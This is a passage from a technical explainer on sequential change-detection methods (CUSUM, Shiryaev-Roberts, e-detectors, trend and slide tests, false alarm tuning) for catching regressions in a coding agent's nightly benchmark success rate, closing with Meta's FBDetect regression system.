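No single test is fastest for every possible starting date. A test could be very alert in its first week and sluggish afterwards, and it would beat CUSUM whenever the drop came in that week. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a test by its worst case. *Lorden's criterion* is the largest value of

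E[T − ν | results up to night ν]

where T is the night of the alarm and ν is the last night before the drop. The maximum covers every possible ν and every possible history of results up to that night. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero when the drop begins, and the delays above assume this. If the total happens to be higher, the alarm comes sooner.

Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the smallest possible when false alarms are very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, for any false alarm interval, no other test with at least the same interval has a shorter worst-case delay. His result assumes that the nightly results are independent and that the operators know their distribution before and after the drop.

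In *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), Moustakides defends planning for the worst possible history against the objection that it is too pessimistic. His defense applies when the timing of a change may depend on everything observed so far, as it does if an agent decides what to edit after seeing recent results.

The optimality result also assumes that every extra night of delay does the same harm. If the harm grows fast enough, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best test, according to *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016), though a modified version is optimal when the harm grows exponentially. The assumption matters for coding agents because undetected mistakes made later work fail more often in the benchmark experiments.

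#### When the assumptions are wrong

The operators have to choose D before they know how large the drop will be, but a wrong guess delays detection fairly little. A CUSUM set for half a point detects a one-point drop in about 12 nights, compared with 10 if it were set for one point. It detects a quarter-point drop in about 95 nights, compared with 83 if it were set for a quarter point.

Underestimating the noise is much worse. If the tasks come from a limited number of repositories, the true standard error could be 1.6 points instead of 1. A CUSUM designed for 1 point would then raise a false alarm about every 95 nights instead of every 1,000. The test's output would not reveal the mistake, so operators might spend months investigating drops that never happened.

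### Shiryaev-Roberts

A close relative of CUSUM, the *Shiryaev-Roberts procedure*, leads to tests that don't depend on knowing the noise. It updates its total R by the rule

R(tonight) = (1 + R(last night)) × L

where L is tonight's likelihood ratio, not its logarithm. On the eight nights in the table, R goes from 0.6 to 2.4, 2.6, 2.0, 3.6, 9.5, 7.6 and 14.5.

The rule is easier to understand as a betting game. Every night a new gambler arrives with $1 and starts betting that the success rate has dropped. Each gambler bets all their money every night, and it is multiplied by that night's likelihood ratio. In a healthy system these bets are fair, so each gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. R is the gamblers' combined wealth, while CUSUM uses only the wealth of the richest gambler.

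After n healthy nights, n gamblers have arrived and their combined expected wealth is $n. Their expected wealth still equals the expected number of gamblers if the operators use the results to decide when to stop. If the operators stop when R reaches 1,000, the gamblers hold at least $1,000 between them, so on average at least 1,000 gamblers must have arrived. The false alarm interval is therefore at least 1,000 nights.

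Because R usually overshoots the threshold, a threshold of 748 is enough for an interval of 1,000 nights in the running example. The worst-case delay is then 34 nights, slightly longer than CUSUM's 31. But Shiryaev-Roberts is optimal when the drop comes after a long period of monitoring and the operators restart the test after each false alarm. Moustakides and colleagues put the average delay in that situation at 27.4 nights, against 28.0 for CUSUM, which is too small a difference to decide between the tests. The difference is larger for a drop of 0.1 points, with 194 nights against 206.

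### E-processes and e-detectors

The betting argument works even if the bets are worse than fair, because the gamblers then take longer to reach any given sum. The operators therefore only need bets that nobody can expect to profit from while the system is healthy, and they don't need to know the exact distribution of healthy results.

An *e-process* is the wealth of one such gambler, the kind of stake that the approval gate PACE uses. Formally, it is a sequence of non-negative values E whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the operators stop, for every distribution that counts as healthy:

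E[E_τ] ≤ 1

Here τ is any *stopping time*, a rule for stopping that uses only the results so far. In a healthy system, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α, and this guarantee is enough for a single decision like PACE's. For continuous monitoring, an e-process has the same weakness as Wald's test, because a gambler who starts betting on the first night has usually lost nearly everything before the drop comes.

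Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, fix this by starting a new e-process every night. An *e-detector* is a non-negative running total M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time and every healthy distribution. Its expected value can grow by no more than 1 a night. Adding up the e-processes gives a Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector, and taking the largest gives a CUSUM one.

Suppose the operators raise an alarm on the first night N when M reaches 1/a. Then M_N is at least 1/a, and the definition gives

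1/a ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N]

So the false alarm interval is at least 1/a nights. For an interval of at least 1,000 nights, operators can set the threshold to 1,000 without simulations or a long record of healthy results.

#### A bet for the running example

The operators can reverse PACE's bet and make it much smaller. The stake grows by 3.1% whenever only the reference version succeeds and shrinks by 3.1% whenever only the current version does. The 3.1% is the half-point drop (0.005) divided by the variance of a single paired difference (0.16). If the current version is at least as good as the reference, the expected profit is zero or less, however hard the tasks are and however often the versions disagree.

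The bet detects a drop almost as quickly as the normal likelihood ratio does. On a night when the current version loses 132 disagreements and wins 124, a half-point loss, the stake grows by 13%, and the likelihood ratio grows by the same amount.

Each task has to be a fresh random draw. If 32 tasks share a repository, a few early failures make further failures there more likely, so a gambler could profit even without a drop. In that case, the operators should draw repositories at random each night and place one bet per repository, on the average result of its tasks. Detection takes longer because the data contain less information than 1,600 independent tasks would.

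#### What the guarantee costs

With the same likelihood ratio and a threshold of 1,000, the CUSUM form detects a half-point drop in about 51 nights. That is 20 more than a CUSUM with an exactly calculated threshold, because 1,000 is much higher than necessary and would give a false alarm only about once every 14,000 nights. The Shiryaev-Roberts form takes only about 36 nights at the same threshold. It adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible start of the drop, while the CUSUM uses only the largest. Shin and colleagues recommend it because the sum always reaches the threshold at least as early as the largest ratio does.

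E-detectors also work well when the size of the drop is unknown. The operators can run three of them, for drops of a quarter point, half a point and one point, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 1,000. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. The detector set for half a point can trigger the alarm alone by reaching 3,000, which would take about nine nights longer than reaching 1,000. Using the highest of the three values would generally break the guarantee.

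Shin and colleagues tried the method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average from −1 or below to more than 1. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The method can therefore work on data with no obvious distribution, though this change was large and easy to explain afterwards.

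### How early false alarms can come

The false alarm interval is an average, so a monitor with a long interval can still have a high chance of giving a false alarm early. For example, suppose a useless monitor tosses a coin on the first night, then raises an alarm immediately if it lands heads or waits until night 1,999 if it lands tails. Its false alarm interval is exactly 1,000 nights, but it has a 50% chance of giving a false alarm on the first night.

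Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors can't behave like this. If the threshold is b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t nights is at most t/b. With a threshold of 1,000, that is at most 0.1% on the first night and 3% in the first 30. The limit also holds when the length of the monitoring period depends on the results:

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/b

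where T is the night of the false alarm and σ is any stopping time. Operators might, for example, extend a trial when the results look suspicious.

The main result is the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying this inequality for every stopping time is equivalent to some e-detector with threshold b. Operators who want this protection therefore lose nothing in principle by using only e-detectors, but the proof does not provide a fast one for a particular problem.

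Rules that guarantee only the average interval correspond to a broader class, which Ramdas calls *weak e-detectors*. Averaging these detectors can break the guarantee. For example, suppose one monitor raises an alarm on the first night if a coin lands heads, and another does so if the same coin lands tails. Their average always reaches half the threshold that night.

Accepting more early false alarms can be worthwhile if a drop is especially likely at the start, such as just after a major upgrade. In one of Ramdas's examples, two single-night alarms have a false alarm interval of 100 nights and are designed to detect a drop of one standard error. The first uses the same threshold every night and catches a drop on the first night 9% of the time. The second has a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first night and a stricter threshold afterwards. It catches a drop on the first night 39% of the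 time, but its worst-case delay is 11.5 nights instead of 10.8.

### Which test suits which data

The choice depends mostly on how much the operators know about the noise and the drop:

| Situation | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Well-understood noise, and a clear idea of the smallest drop that matters | CUSUM |
| Well-understood noise, but a drop of unknown size | Adaptive CUSUM or generalized likelihood ratio test |
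| Uncertain noise, or noise that varies from night to night | Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector |
| A sudden collapse of several points | Single-night alarm |

An *adaptive CUSUM* replaces D with an estimate from recent nights, leaving out tonight's result so that the same data don't both set the bet and decide it. The *generalized likelihood ratio test* goes further. For every possible starting night, it uses whatever size of drop best fits the results since then. If the differences since that night add up to a negative total S over j nights, the evidence is

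S²/(2js²)

and the test takes the largest value over all starting nights.

Wang and Xie note that this test needs more memory and computing time as the record grows, a serious drawback for high-speed data. They describe a version that looks back over a limited window, which should cover at least 55 nights for a half-point drop and a 1,000-night interval. The full test is practical in the running example, which produces only 365 differences a year. However, searching over more possibilities requires a higher threshold, and the operators still need the standard error to set it.

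A single-night alarm is a useful addition to any of these tests. With a threshold of −4 points, it would go off falsely about once in 86 years and would catch a 5-point collapse on the first night 84% of the time. CUSUM would typically need two nights to catch the same collapse.

For the nightly comparison as a whole, the Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector is probably the best default. It takes five or six nights longer than a perfectly calibrated CUSUM to detect a half-point drop, but its false alarm interval holds even if the noise estimate is wrong. That guarantee covers only false alarms. The delays in this section are for a drop that arrives all at once and stays the same size. A loss that grows by 0.02 points a night takes longer to detect.

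## Detecting a gradual slide

The success rate in the running example slides by 0.02 points a night and never drops suddenly. Tests designed for a sudden drop can still detect such a slide, but the detection delay follows a different formula.

### How long a slide goes undetected

When the current version is D points worse than the reference, each night adds D²/(2s²) to the log-likelihood ratio on average, provided the operators set the test for exactly that loss. In a slide of b points a night, the loss on night j is bj. After n nights, the evidence adds up to

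b²(1² + 2² + … + n²)/(2s²) ≈ b²n³/(6s²)

A threshold of ln G guarantees a false alarm interval of at least G nights. The evidence reaches that threshold after about

n ≈ (6s² ln G/b²)^(1/3)

nights. Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999), in *Detecting a Change in Regression*, proved a general version of this result. When the false alarm interval is very long, no test can be appreciably faster in the worst case than the time the evidence takes to reach ln G, and both CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts achieve this. The evidence grows in proportion to n after a sudden drop and to n³ during a steady slide.

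With a false alarm interval of 1,000 nights, the formula gives:

| Slide (points a night) | Delay (nights) | Loss at the alarm (points) | Extra failures by then, at 1,000 user tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 47 | 0.9 | 220 |
| 0.002 | 218 | 0.4 | 475 |

A slower slide triggers the alarm at a smaller loss, but by then users have lived with the loss for much longer. A slide ten times slower does roughly twice as much total harm before the alarm.

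Running more tasks each night shortens the detection delay less for a gradual slide than for a sudden drop. The delay for a slide is proportional to the cube root of the variance, so halving the delay takes eight times as many tasks, or 12,800 a night. Halving it for a sudden drop takes roughly twice as many.

These figures are approximations for a test that matches the slide's true rate, and real delays are usually shorter. *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, by Knoth, reproduces delays that F. F. Gan published in 1992 for a CUSUM set for a drop of half a standard error. This is the previous section's half-point CUSUM with a slightly lower threshold, which gives a false alarm about every 740 nights. It detects the slide of 0.02 points a night after 35 nights and the slide of 0.002 after 129, where the formula gives 46 and 215. The delays are shorter partly because ln G is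 a higher threshold than necessary, and partly by chance, since a monitor with this false alarm interval has about a 16% chance of raising an alarm within 129 nights even if nothing is wrong. On Gan's figures, the slower slide does only about a third more total harm before detection than the faster one.

### Why a rolling baseline fails

A baseline that moves with the system falls as the system degrades, as the 30-night average did earlier. If the operators compare each night's version with the one from ten nights before, the gap reaches 0.2 points and stays there however long the slide continues.

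With a false alarm interval of 1,000 nights and the same nightly noise, a CUSUM takes about 111 nights to detect a constant gap of 0.2 points, by which time the true loss is more than 2 points. For the slide of 0.002 points a night, the gap is only 0.02 points and detection takes about 680 nights, roughly two-thirds of the false alarm interval.

Subtracting each night's result from the next causes a similar problem. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, explain that this turns a slide into a small constant shift but doubles the variance. When they tried it on simulated data from a deteriorating aircraft engine, a rise that was obvious in one sensor's readings almost disappeared, and a CUSUM on the differences rose slowly. A CUSUM on the original readings rose reasonably fast but gave a poor estimate of when the deterioration began.

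Estimating the normal trend from the system's own history can also hide a slide. Yakir and colleagues point out that if the trend before the change is unknown, a slide that was there from the start looks the same as no change. Comparing the current version with a frozen reference version avoids this because the two are identical on the first night, so the operators know the true difference starts at zero.

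### Standard monitors on a steady slide

The main alternative to CUSUM is the *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA), which gives older results steadily less weight:

average(tonight) = (1 − λ) × average(last night) + λd

The alarm goes off when this average falls too far below zero. A result loses half its weight in about 20 nights when λ is 0.035, and in less than three when λ is 0.23.

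Knoth's CUSUM page and its companion, *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, give delays for both methods at the same false alarm interval of about 1,730 nights. With a standard error of 1 point, they are:

| Slide (points a night) | Formula | CUSUM set for 0.5 points | CUSUM set for 1.5 points | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 355 | 231 | 317 | 215 | 297 |
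| 0.01 | 76 | 57 | 69 | 56 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

How a chart is tuned matters more than whether it is a CUSUM or an EWMA. A CUSUM set for a small drop or an EWMA with a long memory works better on slow slides and only slightly worse on fast ones. Combining the two methods doesn't help much. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines a chart that feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM, and finds that a plain CUSUM with a suitable setting does as well or better except on very small shifts.

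Shiryaev-Roberts, the basis of the e-detector recommended in the previous section, also handles slides well. In Knoth's simulations in *Compute ARLs of Shiryaev-Roberts schemes under drift*, a version set to detect a 1-point drop, with a false alarm interval of 500 nights, detected the slide of 0.02 points a night after 33 nights.

Single-night alarms are much slower. In the results of *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991), as reproduced by RDocumentation, a single-night alarm takes 96 nights to detect a slide of 0.01 standard errors a night. Adding rules that react to several moderately bad nights close together reduces this to between 73 and 84 nights. The best EWMA takes 54.

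#### Trend tests

Operators might instead fit a straight line to the nightly differences and test whether it slopes downwards. The standard error of the slope over n nights is about √(12s²/n³). Forcing the line to start at zero, where the true difference started, halves the standard error. Operators who leave the starting point free therefore need about 59% more nights to get equally strong evidence.

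A trend test measures how fast the success rate is falling, not how far it has fallen. If the rate falls by 3 points and then levels off, a line fitted to the last 60 nights will be flat again two months later, even though the rate is still 3 points lower. Running the test every night also makes false alarms more likely, as repeating any ordinary significance test does.

### Tests designed for a slide

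A CUSUM set for a half-point drop gives every night the same weight. A test designed for a slide gives more weight to later nights, when the loss should be larger. If the slide began j nights ago, the generalized likelihood ratio test for a slide uses

W = 1 × d₁ + 2 × d₂ + … + j × d_j

A = 1² + 2² + … + j²

where d₁ is the difference on the first night of the supposed slide. The best estimate of the rate of decline is −W/A, and when W is negative, the evidence is W²/(2s²A). As in the version for sudden drops, the test takes the largest value over all starting nights.

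Xu, Wang and Reynolds (2013), in *A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean*, found that over a wide range of rates, this test detects linear slides faster than the version for sudden drops. It also estimates more accurately when the slide began, and operators only have to choose the alarm threshold. But its advantage over a well-chosen CUSUM may be small. By the same first-order reasoning as above, a CUSUM set to detect a half-point drop takes about 50 nights to detect the running example's slide, compared with 47 for a test set to the exact rate.

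#### Choosing a window

The slide test has to keep the old results because it can't use CUSUM's simple nightly update. For a sudden drop, tonight's result adds the same evidence whichever night the drop began. But a slide that began 40 nights ago should have lowered the score by 0.8 points by now, and one that began five nights ago by only 0.1, so the evidence depends on the starting night. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) show in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* that an extreme new result can make an earlier starting date more likely than the one that fitted best the night before.

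The search covers only a recent window, which has to be longer than the expected delay. The window must therefore exceed 47 nights for the slide of 0.02 points a night and 218 nights for the slide of 0.002.

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) describes an adaptive CUSUM that estimates the size of the loss from a shorter window of recent results and keeps the simple nightly update. The paper's theory covers a drop that stays the same size, but the estimate can also follow a gradual slide.

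The window must still be long enough to average out the noise. Yakir and colleagues propose using only the previous night's result as the estimate, and prove that this works well when the false alarm interval is extremely long. But in the running example, a single result is so noisy that the total tends to fall until the loss exceeds 1 point, which takes 50 nights. If the estimate is instead the average of the previous ten nights, the total starts to rise once the loss is about a third of a point.

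#### Slides in one type of task

A slide may affect only some types of task. Cao and colleagues monitor many sensors at once and assume that each has a small probability of being affected. Their approach also works with task types in place of sensors. Suppose the 1,600 nightly tasks fall into ten equal types, and one type causes the entire overall loss of 0.02 points a night. That type loses 0.2 points a night, ten times the overall rate, but its standard error is only about three times that of the overall result. Monitoring the types this way reduces the first-order delay from 47 nights to about 25, including the extra time needed because the affected type is unknown.

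#### Estimating when the slide began

The start of a slide is much harder to date than a sudden drop. After 47 nights of the running example's slide, if the rate of decline is unknown, the estimated starting date has a standard error of about 15 nights, during which the agent makes 150 changes. *Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression* (2025) shows that the smallest achievable error is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data for a sudden jump, but only to its cube root for a change in slope, so eight times as much data would only roughly halve the error in dating the start of a slide.

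### Testing whether the loss is large enough to matter

All these tests start by assuming that the current version is no worse than the reference. An agent that makes ten changes a day will almost certainly make some small difference, so a sensitive enough monitor will eventually raise an alarm about a loss too small to matter. In Knoth's figures, the CUSUM set for half a point correctly detects a slide of 0.0005 points a night after 345 nights, but the total loss by then is 0.17 points, which few operators would want to act on.

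A *relevant-change test* asks instead whether the loss is larger than a tolerance chosen in advance. Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, developed one for averages that change smoothly over time. In the running example, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 1 point.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the nightly differences.
3. Find the curve's greatest distance from its starting value.
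4. Report a relevant change only if this distance exceeds the tolerance by more than noise could plausibly explain.

The starting value is a better baseline for the test than the average over the whole period. In a steady decline, the average lies halfway between the starting and final values, so measuring from it would hide half of the decline.

*A distribution free test for changes in the trend function* (Heinrichs and Dette, 2020) uses the squared distance summed over the whole period instead of the greatest distance. A short, deep dip therefore counts for less than a moderate loss that lasts for months. The test also allows the noise to change over time and doesn't need a separate estimate of the noise level.

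Both tests analyse a completed stretch of data, so running them every night would produce too many false alarms. For nightly use, operators can build the tolerance into a CUSUM or an e-detector. If the tolerance is T and they want to detect losses at least D beyond it, each night adds

−(D/s²)(d + T + D/2)

to the log-likelihood ratio. As long as the true loss is no more than T, the corresponding bet has no expected profit, even if the loss moves up and down every night. The false alarm guarantee therefore covers an agent that keeps changing but stays within the tolerance.

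With a 1-point tolerance, the loss in the running example reaches the tolerance on night 50. A CUSUM set to detect a loss half a point beyond the tolerance raises an alarm about 36 nights later, when the loss is about 1.7 points. Operators who need to act before the loss reaches 1 point therefore need a tolerance well below 1 point.

This test puts the burden of proof on the opposite side from a non-inferiority test, which approves a version only if the data show that the loss is *within* the margin. If the true loss is close to 1 point, a monitor with a 1-point tolerance will rarely raise an alarm, but a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin will also rarely approve the version. The lack of an alarm is therefore not evidence that the agent is safe to approve.

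### Slides that stop or reverse

Real declines may not continue in a straight line. Suppose the slide stops after 30 nights, leaving the success rate 0.6 points lower. A test designed for this exact pattern would need about 58 nights from the start to detect it, and a CUSUM tuned to a drop of half a point would need about 61. A test designed for an endless slide of 0.02 points a night would need about 72, because the results after night 30 no longer fit such a slide.

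*Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts* (Han and Tsung, 2005) studies changes that eventually level off. It proves that when the interval between false alarms is long, the generalized likelihood ratio test (GLRT) detects these changes faster than the Cuscore and CUSUM charts for almost any final level. The Cuscore chart weights each result by a pattern of change chosen in advance, so it suits operators who know what kind of decline to expect.

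A temporary decline may end before it produces enough evidence for an alarm. For example, a success rate that falls by 0.02 points a night for 25 nights and then recovers at the same speed produces less than a third of the evidence needed. Even a test designed for this exact pattern would typically miss the decline unless it reached about 0.75 points before recovering. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) compares several monitors on temporary shifts lasting 20 to 50 observations. EWMA does about as well as the generalized likelihood ratio test, while a simple moving average works best only if its window matches the length of the shift.

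If a loss shrinks but never reaches zero, detection depends on how quickly it shrinks. Liang and colleagues' theory guarantees detection only if the loss shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. A loss that starts at 1 point and shrinks at exactly that rate would take more than half a million nights to produce enough evidence.

#### Declines mixed with gains

To catch a decline that follows a large gain, operators need the second reference version described earlier. If they compare only with the original version, a slide of 0.02 points a night would take 250 nights to cancel a 5-point gain, and CUSUM would accumulate hardly any evidence of the decline before then.

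Another option is to look for a change in slope. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) describes a test that ignores the straight line the results followed before the change, so it can detect a decline from any level. The test may give the wrong date if the slope changes more than once. In one example, the slope changes at times 400 and 600, but a search for a single change places the change at time 500.

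Gains and losses can also alternate from one change to the next. In the version of the running example where individual changes vary in effect, the effects average −0.002 points with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 47 nights, the average loss is 0.94 points, but the actual total typically differs from that by about 1.1 points. The system has roughly a one-in-five chance of being no worse than when it started.

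In that case, it is much easier to tell whether the system has become worse than whether the agent's changes are harmful on average. Even if the operators could measure the success rate perfectly every night, the average decline would take about 250 nights to exceed two standard errors. The alarm should therefore depend on the loss so far, because waiting to prove that the changes are harmful on average would allow most of a year's damage.

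## Setting the false alarm rate

Most of the delays given so far assume a false alarm interval of 1,000 nights. A shorter interval catches losses sooner but stops a healthy agent more often. The right length depends on how harmful late detection and false alarms are, and on how often real losses occur.

### Choosing the interval from costs

A false alarm wastes the time engineers spend looking for a fault that isn't there, and it holds up useful changes. A late alarm costs users extra failures every night until it sounds. Suppose that in the running example:

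- a needless stop costs $4,000
- users submit 1,000 tasks a day and each failure costs $20, so an undetected half-point drop costs $100 a night
- a half-point drop happens about once in 200 nights, or 2,000 changes.

As noted earlier, making the interval ten times longer adds only about 18 nights to the delay in detecting a half-point drop. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, confirmed this rate in a simulation. With the assumed costs, a CUSUM set for a half-point drop gives:

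| False alarm interval (nights) | Detection delay (nights) | Needless stops, per year | Undetected losses, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | $14,600 | $2,700 | $17,300 |
| 300 | 22 | $4,870 | $4,040 | $8,910 |
| 1,000 | 31 | $1,460 | $5,670 | $7,130 |
| 3,000 | 40 | $490 | $7,220 | $7,710 |
| 10,000 | 49 | $150 | $8,960 | $9,110 |

A short calculation gives the cheapest interval directly. Let F be the cost of a needless stop, L the cost of a night of undetected loss, N the average number of nights between real drops, and m the size of a drop in standard errors. With a false alarm interval of G nights, the part of the nightly cost that depends on G is roughly

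F/G + (L/N) × (2/m²) × ln G

The first term falls as G grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

G = (m²/2) × N × F/L

which is 0.125 × 200 × 40, or 1,000 nights.

The inputs are guesses, but moderate errors in them matter little. Any interval from 300 to 3,000 nights between false alarms gives a loss at most 25% above the minimum. If the loss from a needless stop were twice as large, the best interval would double, but the detection delay would grow by only five or six nights.

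A long interval delays detection even less when the loss is gradual. By the first-order formula for a slide, lengthening the interval from 1,000 to 10,000 nights delays detection of the 0.02-point slide by about five nights, from 47 to 52.

The calculation assumes that every night of delay does the same amount of harm. For harm that grows exponentially, Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM, which H. Vincent Poor introduced in 1998. If the harm from another night's delay grows by a factor of β each night, the test adds ln β to each night's contribution to the total. With growth of 1% a night, this adds 0.01, so the total in a healthy system falls by 0.115 a night instead of 0.125 and the alarm becomes slightly more sensitive.

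### Many metrics at once

If operators watch 50 independent metrics, each of which gives a false alarm about once every 1,000 nights, they will get a false alarm about every 20 nights, or 18 a year. Metrics that rise and fall together produce fewer separate false alarms, but usually still far more than one metric would.

#### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to give each metric a false alarm interval of 50,000 nights, which brings the overall interval back to 1,000 nights. The detection delay then doubles from 31 nights to 62 for a half-point drop and grows from 10 nights to about 18 for a one-point drop.

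This wastes evidence when a problem affects several metrics at once. Operators can instead average the metrics' e-detectors and raise an alarm when the average reaches 1,000. A single metric can trigger that alarm by reaching 50,000, and so can ten metrics that each reach 5,000. The guarantee holds even if the metrics are correlated.

The best way to combine metrics depends on how many of them a problem affects. Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated data streams, with each method set to average about 1,000 time steps between false alarms. Methods that discount weak evidence from individual streams were fastest when the change affected only one stream. When it affected most of them, the fastest method was one that estimates all the changes together and shrinks the estimates towards zero. Operators who don't know how many metrics a problem will affect could run one method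 of each type, with a stricter threshold for both to limit false alarms.

#### Limiting the share of false alarms

Operators with many metrics may accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero if there are no alarms. For a single batch of tests, the standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It ranks the 50 metrics by p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if nothing is wrong. To limit the rate to 10%, it finds the largest k such that the k lowest p-values are all at most k × 0.2%, and flags those k metrics. If only one metric looks bad, it is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.2%, but ten metrics are all flagged if each has a p-value of at most 2%.

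Continuous monitoring makes it much harder to limit the share of alarms that are false. If nothing ever goes wrong, every alarm is false, so a single alarm makes that share 100%. Keeping the expected share below 10% in that case means keeping the chance of ever raising an alarm below 10%, however many years the monitor runs. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that do this with CUSUM thresholds that rise over time, but a drop that comes late may take very long to detect.

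*Error over patience*, a 2025 proposal by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, lets the permitted false discovery rate grow with the length of monitoring. With a limit of 0.1% a night, the rate can be at most 3% after 30 nights and 10% after 100. After 1,000 nights the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer restricts anything.

#### Limiting false alarms within a moving window

A team may care most about how often an ordinary month will include a false alarm. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, limit the probability of at least one false alarm in any window of a chosen length. Their method sets the threshold by simulation:

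1. Simulate many histories in which nothing changes.
2. Run the monitor on each one and record its most extreme result in the window.
3. Choose the threshold that only the permitted share of those results would cross.

The simulation accounts for the fact that results on neighbouring days are similar because they use much of the same data. The usual corrections ignore this. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the permitted error by the number of days, which makes the test too strict. With ten measurements a day, a 14-day window and a target of 10%, the simulations gave:

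| Method | Chance of a false alarm in 14 days | Chance of detecting a shift of one standard deviation in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test every day | 26% | 81% |
| Threshold set by simulation | 11% | 63% |
| Bonferroni correction | 6% | 49% |
| Šidák correction | 6% | 49% |

If false alarms come at a steady rate, a 10% chance in 30 nights means one false alarm about every 285 nights on average. Martin and colleagues accepted a much higher rate on real smartphone data, 20% in seven days, or about one false alarm a month. They detected 86 changes in the movements of 34 of 40 young people, but nobody knows how many of those changes were real.

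To apply the same method to 50 metrics, operators could resample whole nights of the reference version running against itself, which preserves the correlations between metrics. But the threshold is only as accurate as the simulated histories, and Martin and colleagues have not yet tested how well it works when the data change gradually.

The right remedy depends on what the alarm does. If any alarm stops the agent, the overall time between false alarms matters most, so stricter thresholds or averaged e-detectors fit best. If each alarm only opens an investigation, the share of alarms that are false is a better guide to whether the investigations are worthwhile.

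### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose that 10 of the agent's 3,650 changes in a year each lower the success rate by 3 points and the rest are harmless. The per-change test with a 2-point threshold catches 84% of the damaging changes, or about eight. It also rejects 2.28% of the harmless ones, or about 83, so about nine in ten alarms are false.

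The same reasoning applies to continuous monitoring. If real drops come every N nights and false alarms every G nights, the share of alarms that are false is about

N/(N + G)

If a real drop occurs every 200 nights and a false alarm every 1,000, one alarm in six is false. Tracking 50 metrics without adjusting the alarm thresholds raises the false alarm rate to one every 20 nights, so that ten out of eleven alarms are false.

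If operators choose G from the cost formula, this share doesn't depend on how rare real drops are, because the best interval grows in proportion to N. With the costs assumed above, the share is always one in six. If real drops came once every 2,000 nights, the best interval would be 10,000 nights, and the operators would accept a delay of 49 nights to avoid many pointless investigations.

Operators who know roughly how often drops occur can also use that frequency in the test. A method that Albert Shiryaev published in the 1960s calculates the probability each night that a drop has already happened, and raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. If the threshold is 90%, at most 10% of alarms are false, provided the assumed frequency and the noise estimate are right. When the chance of a drop is the same every night, this method minimizes a weighted sum of the false alarm probability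 and the average delay.

#### Confirming an alarm

Running a second test before acting on an alarm can also prevent needless stops. The test needs fresh tasks, because the results that set off the alarm are likely to be unusually bad. Suppose the second test confirms 90% of real drops and 5% of false alarms. For the 50 unadjusted metrics, it would cut false alarms from 18 a year to about one, and the share of alarms that are false from 91% to 36%.

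The cost of confirmation depends on how concentrated the loss is among types of task. Confirming a half-point drop in the overall success rate with this accuracy takes about 55,000 paired tasks, or 34 nights' worth. At 50 cents a run, that costs $55,000, far more than the needless stop it might prevent. But if the whole loss comes from one of ten equally common types of task, that type has lost 5 points, and 550 paired tasks of that type are enough. A confirmation stage therefore works best when the alarm also identifies which type of task got worse.

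### FBDetect at Meta

FBDetect, Meta's system for finding *performance regressions* (changes that make software slower or more expensive to run), is the best-documented attempt to detect very small losses while keeping false alarms low. It monitors about 800,000 series of measurements, including CPU use, memory, speed and error rates, from hundreds of services. Most of the published results concern FrontFaaS, a platform that runs on more than half a million servers and receives thousands of code changes every working day.

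Small regressions matter at Meta's scale. Yoon and colleagues report about 800 regressions a year on the company's serverless platform, with a median size of 0.048% of CPU use. About a tenth were between 0.005% and 0.01%, and those alone would have wasted some 4,000 servers.

#### Making a small change visible

As in the nightly test, the smallest detectable difference is roughly proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of one measurement and n is the number of measurements after the change. Even Meta can't collect enough measurements quickly. In one of the paper's simulations, a rise of 0.005 percentage points in total CPU use became visible only after averaging across 50 million servers.

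FBDetect therefore reduces σ² by measuring each *subroutine*, a named piece of a program, separately. If a program's CPU use is the sum of k similar and independent subroutines, each has 1/k of the total variance, so the smallest detectable change shrinks by a factor of √k. Yoon and colleagues estimate k at about 12,000 for the platform, which makes the factor about 110. This is only a rough guide because real subroutines are neither similar nor independent. In the simulation, with 1,000 subroutines, the same rise became visible with 50,000 servers.

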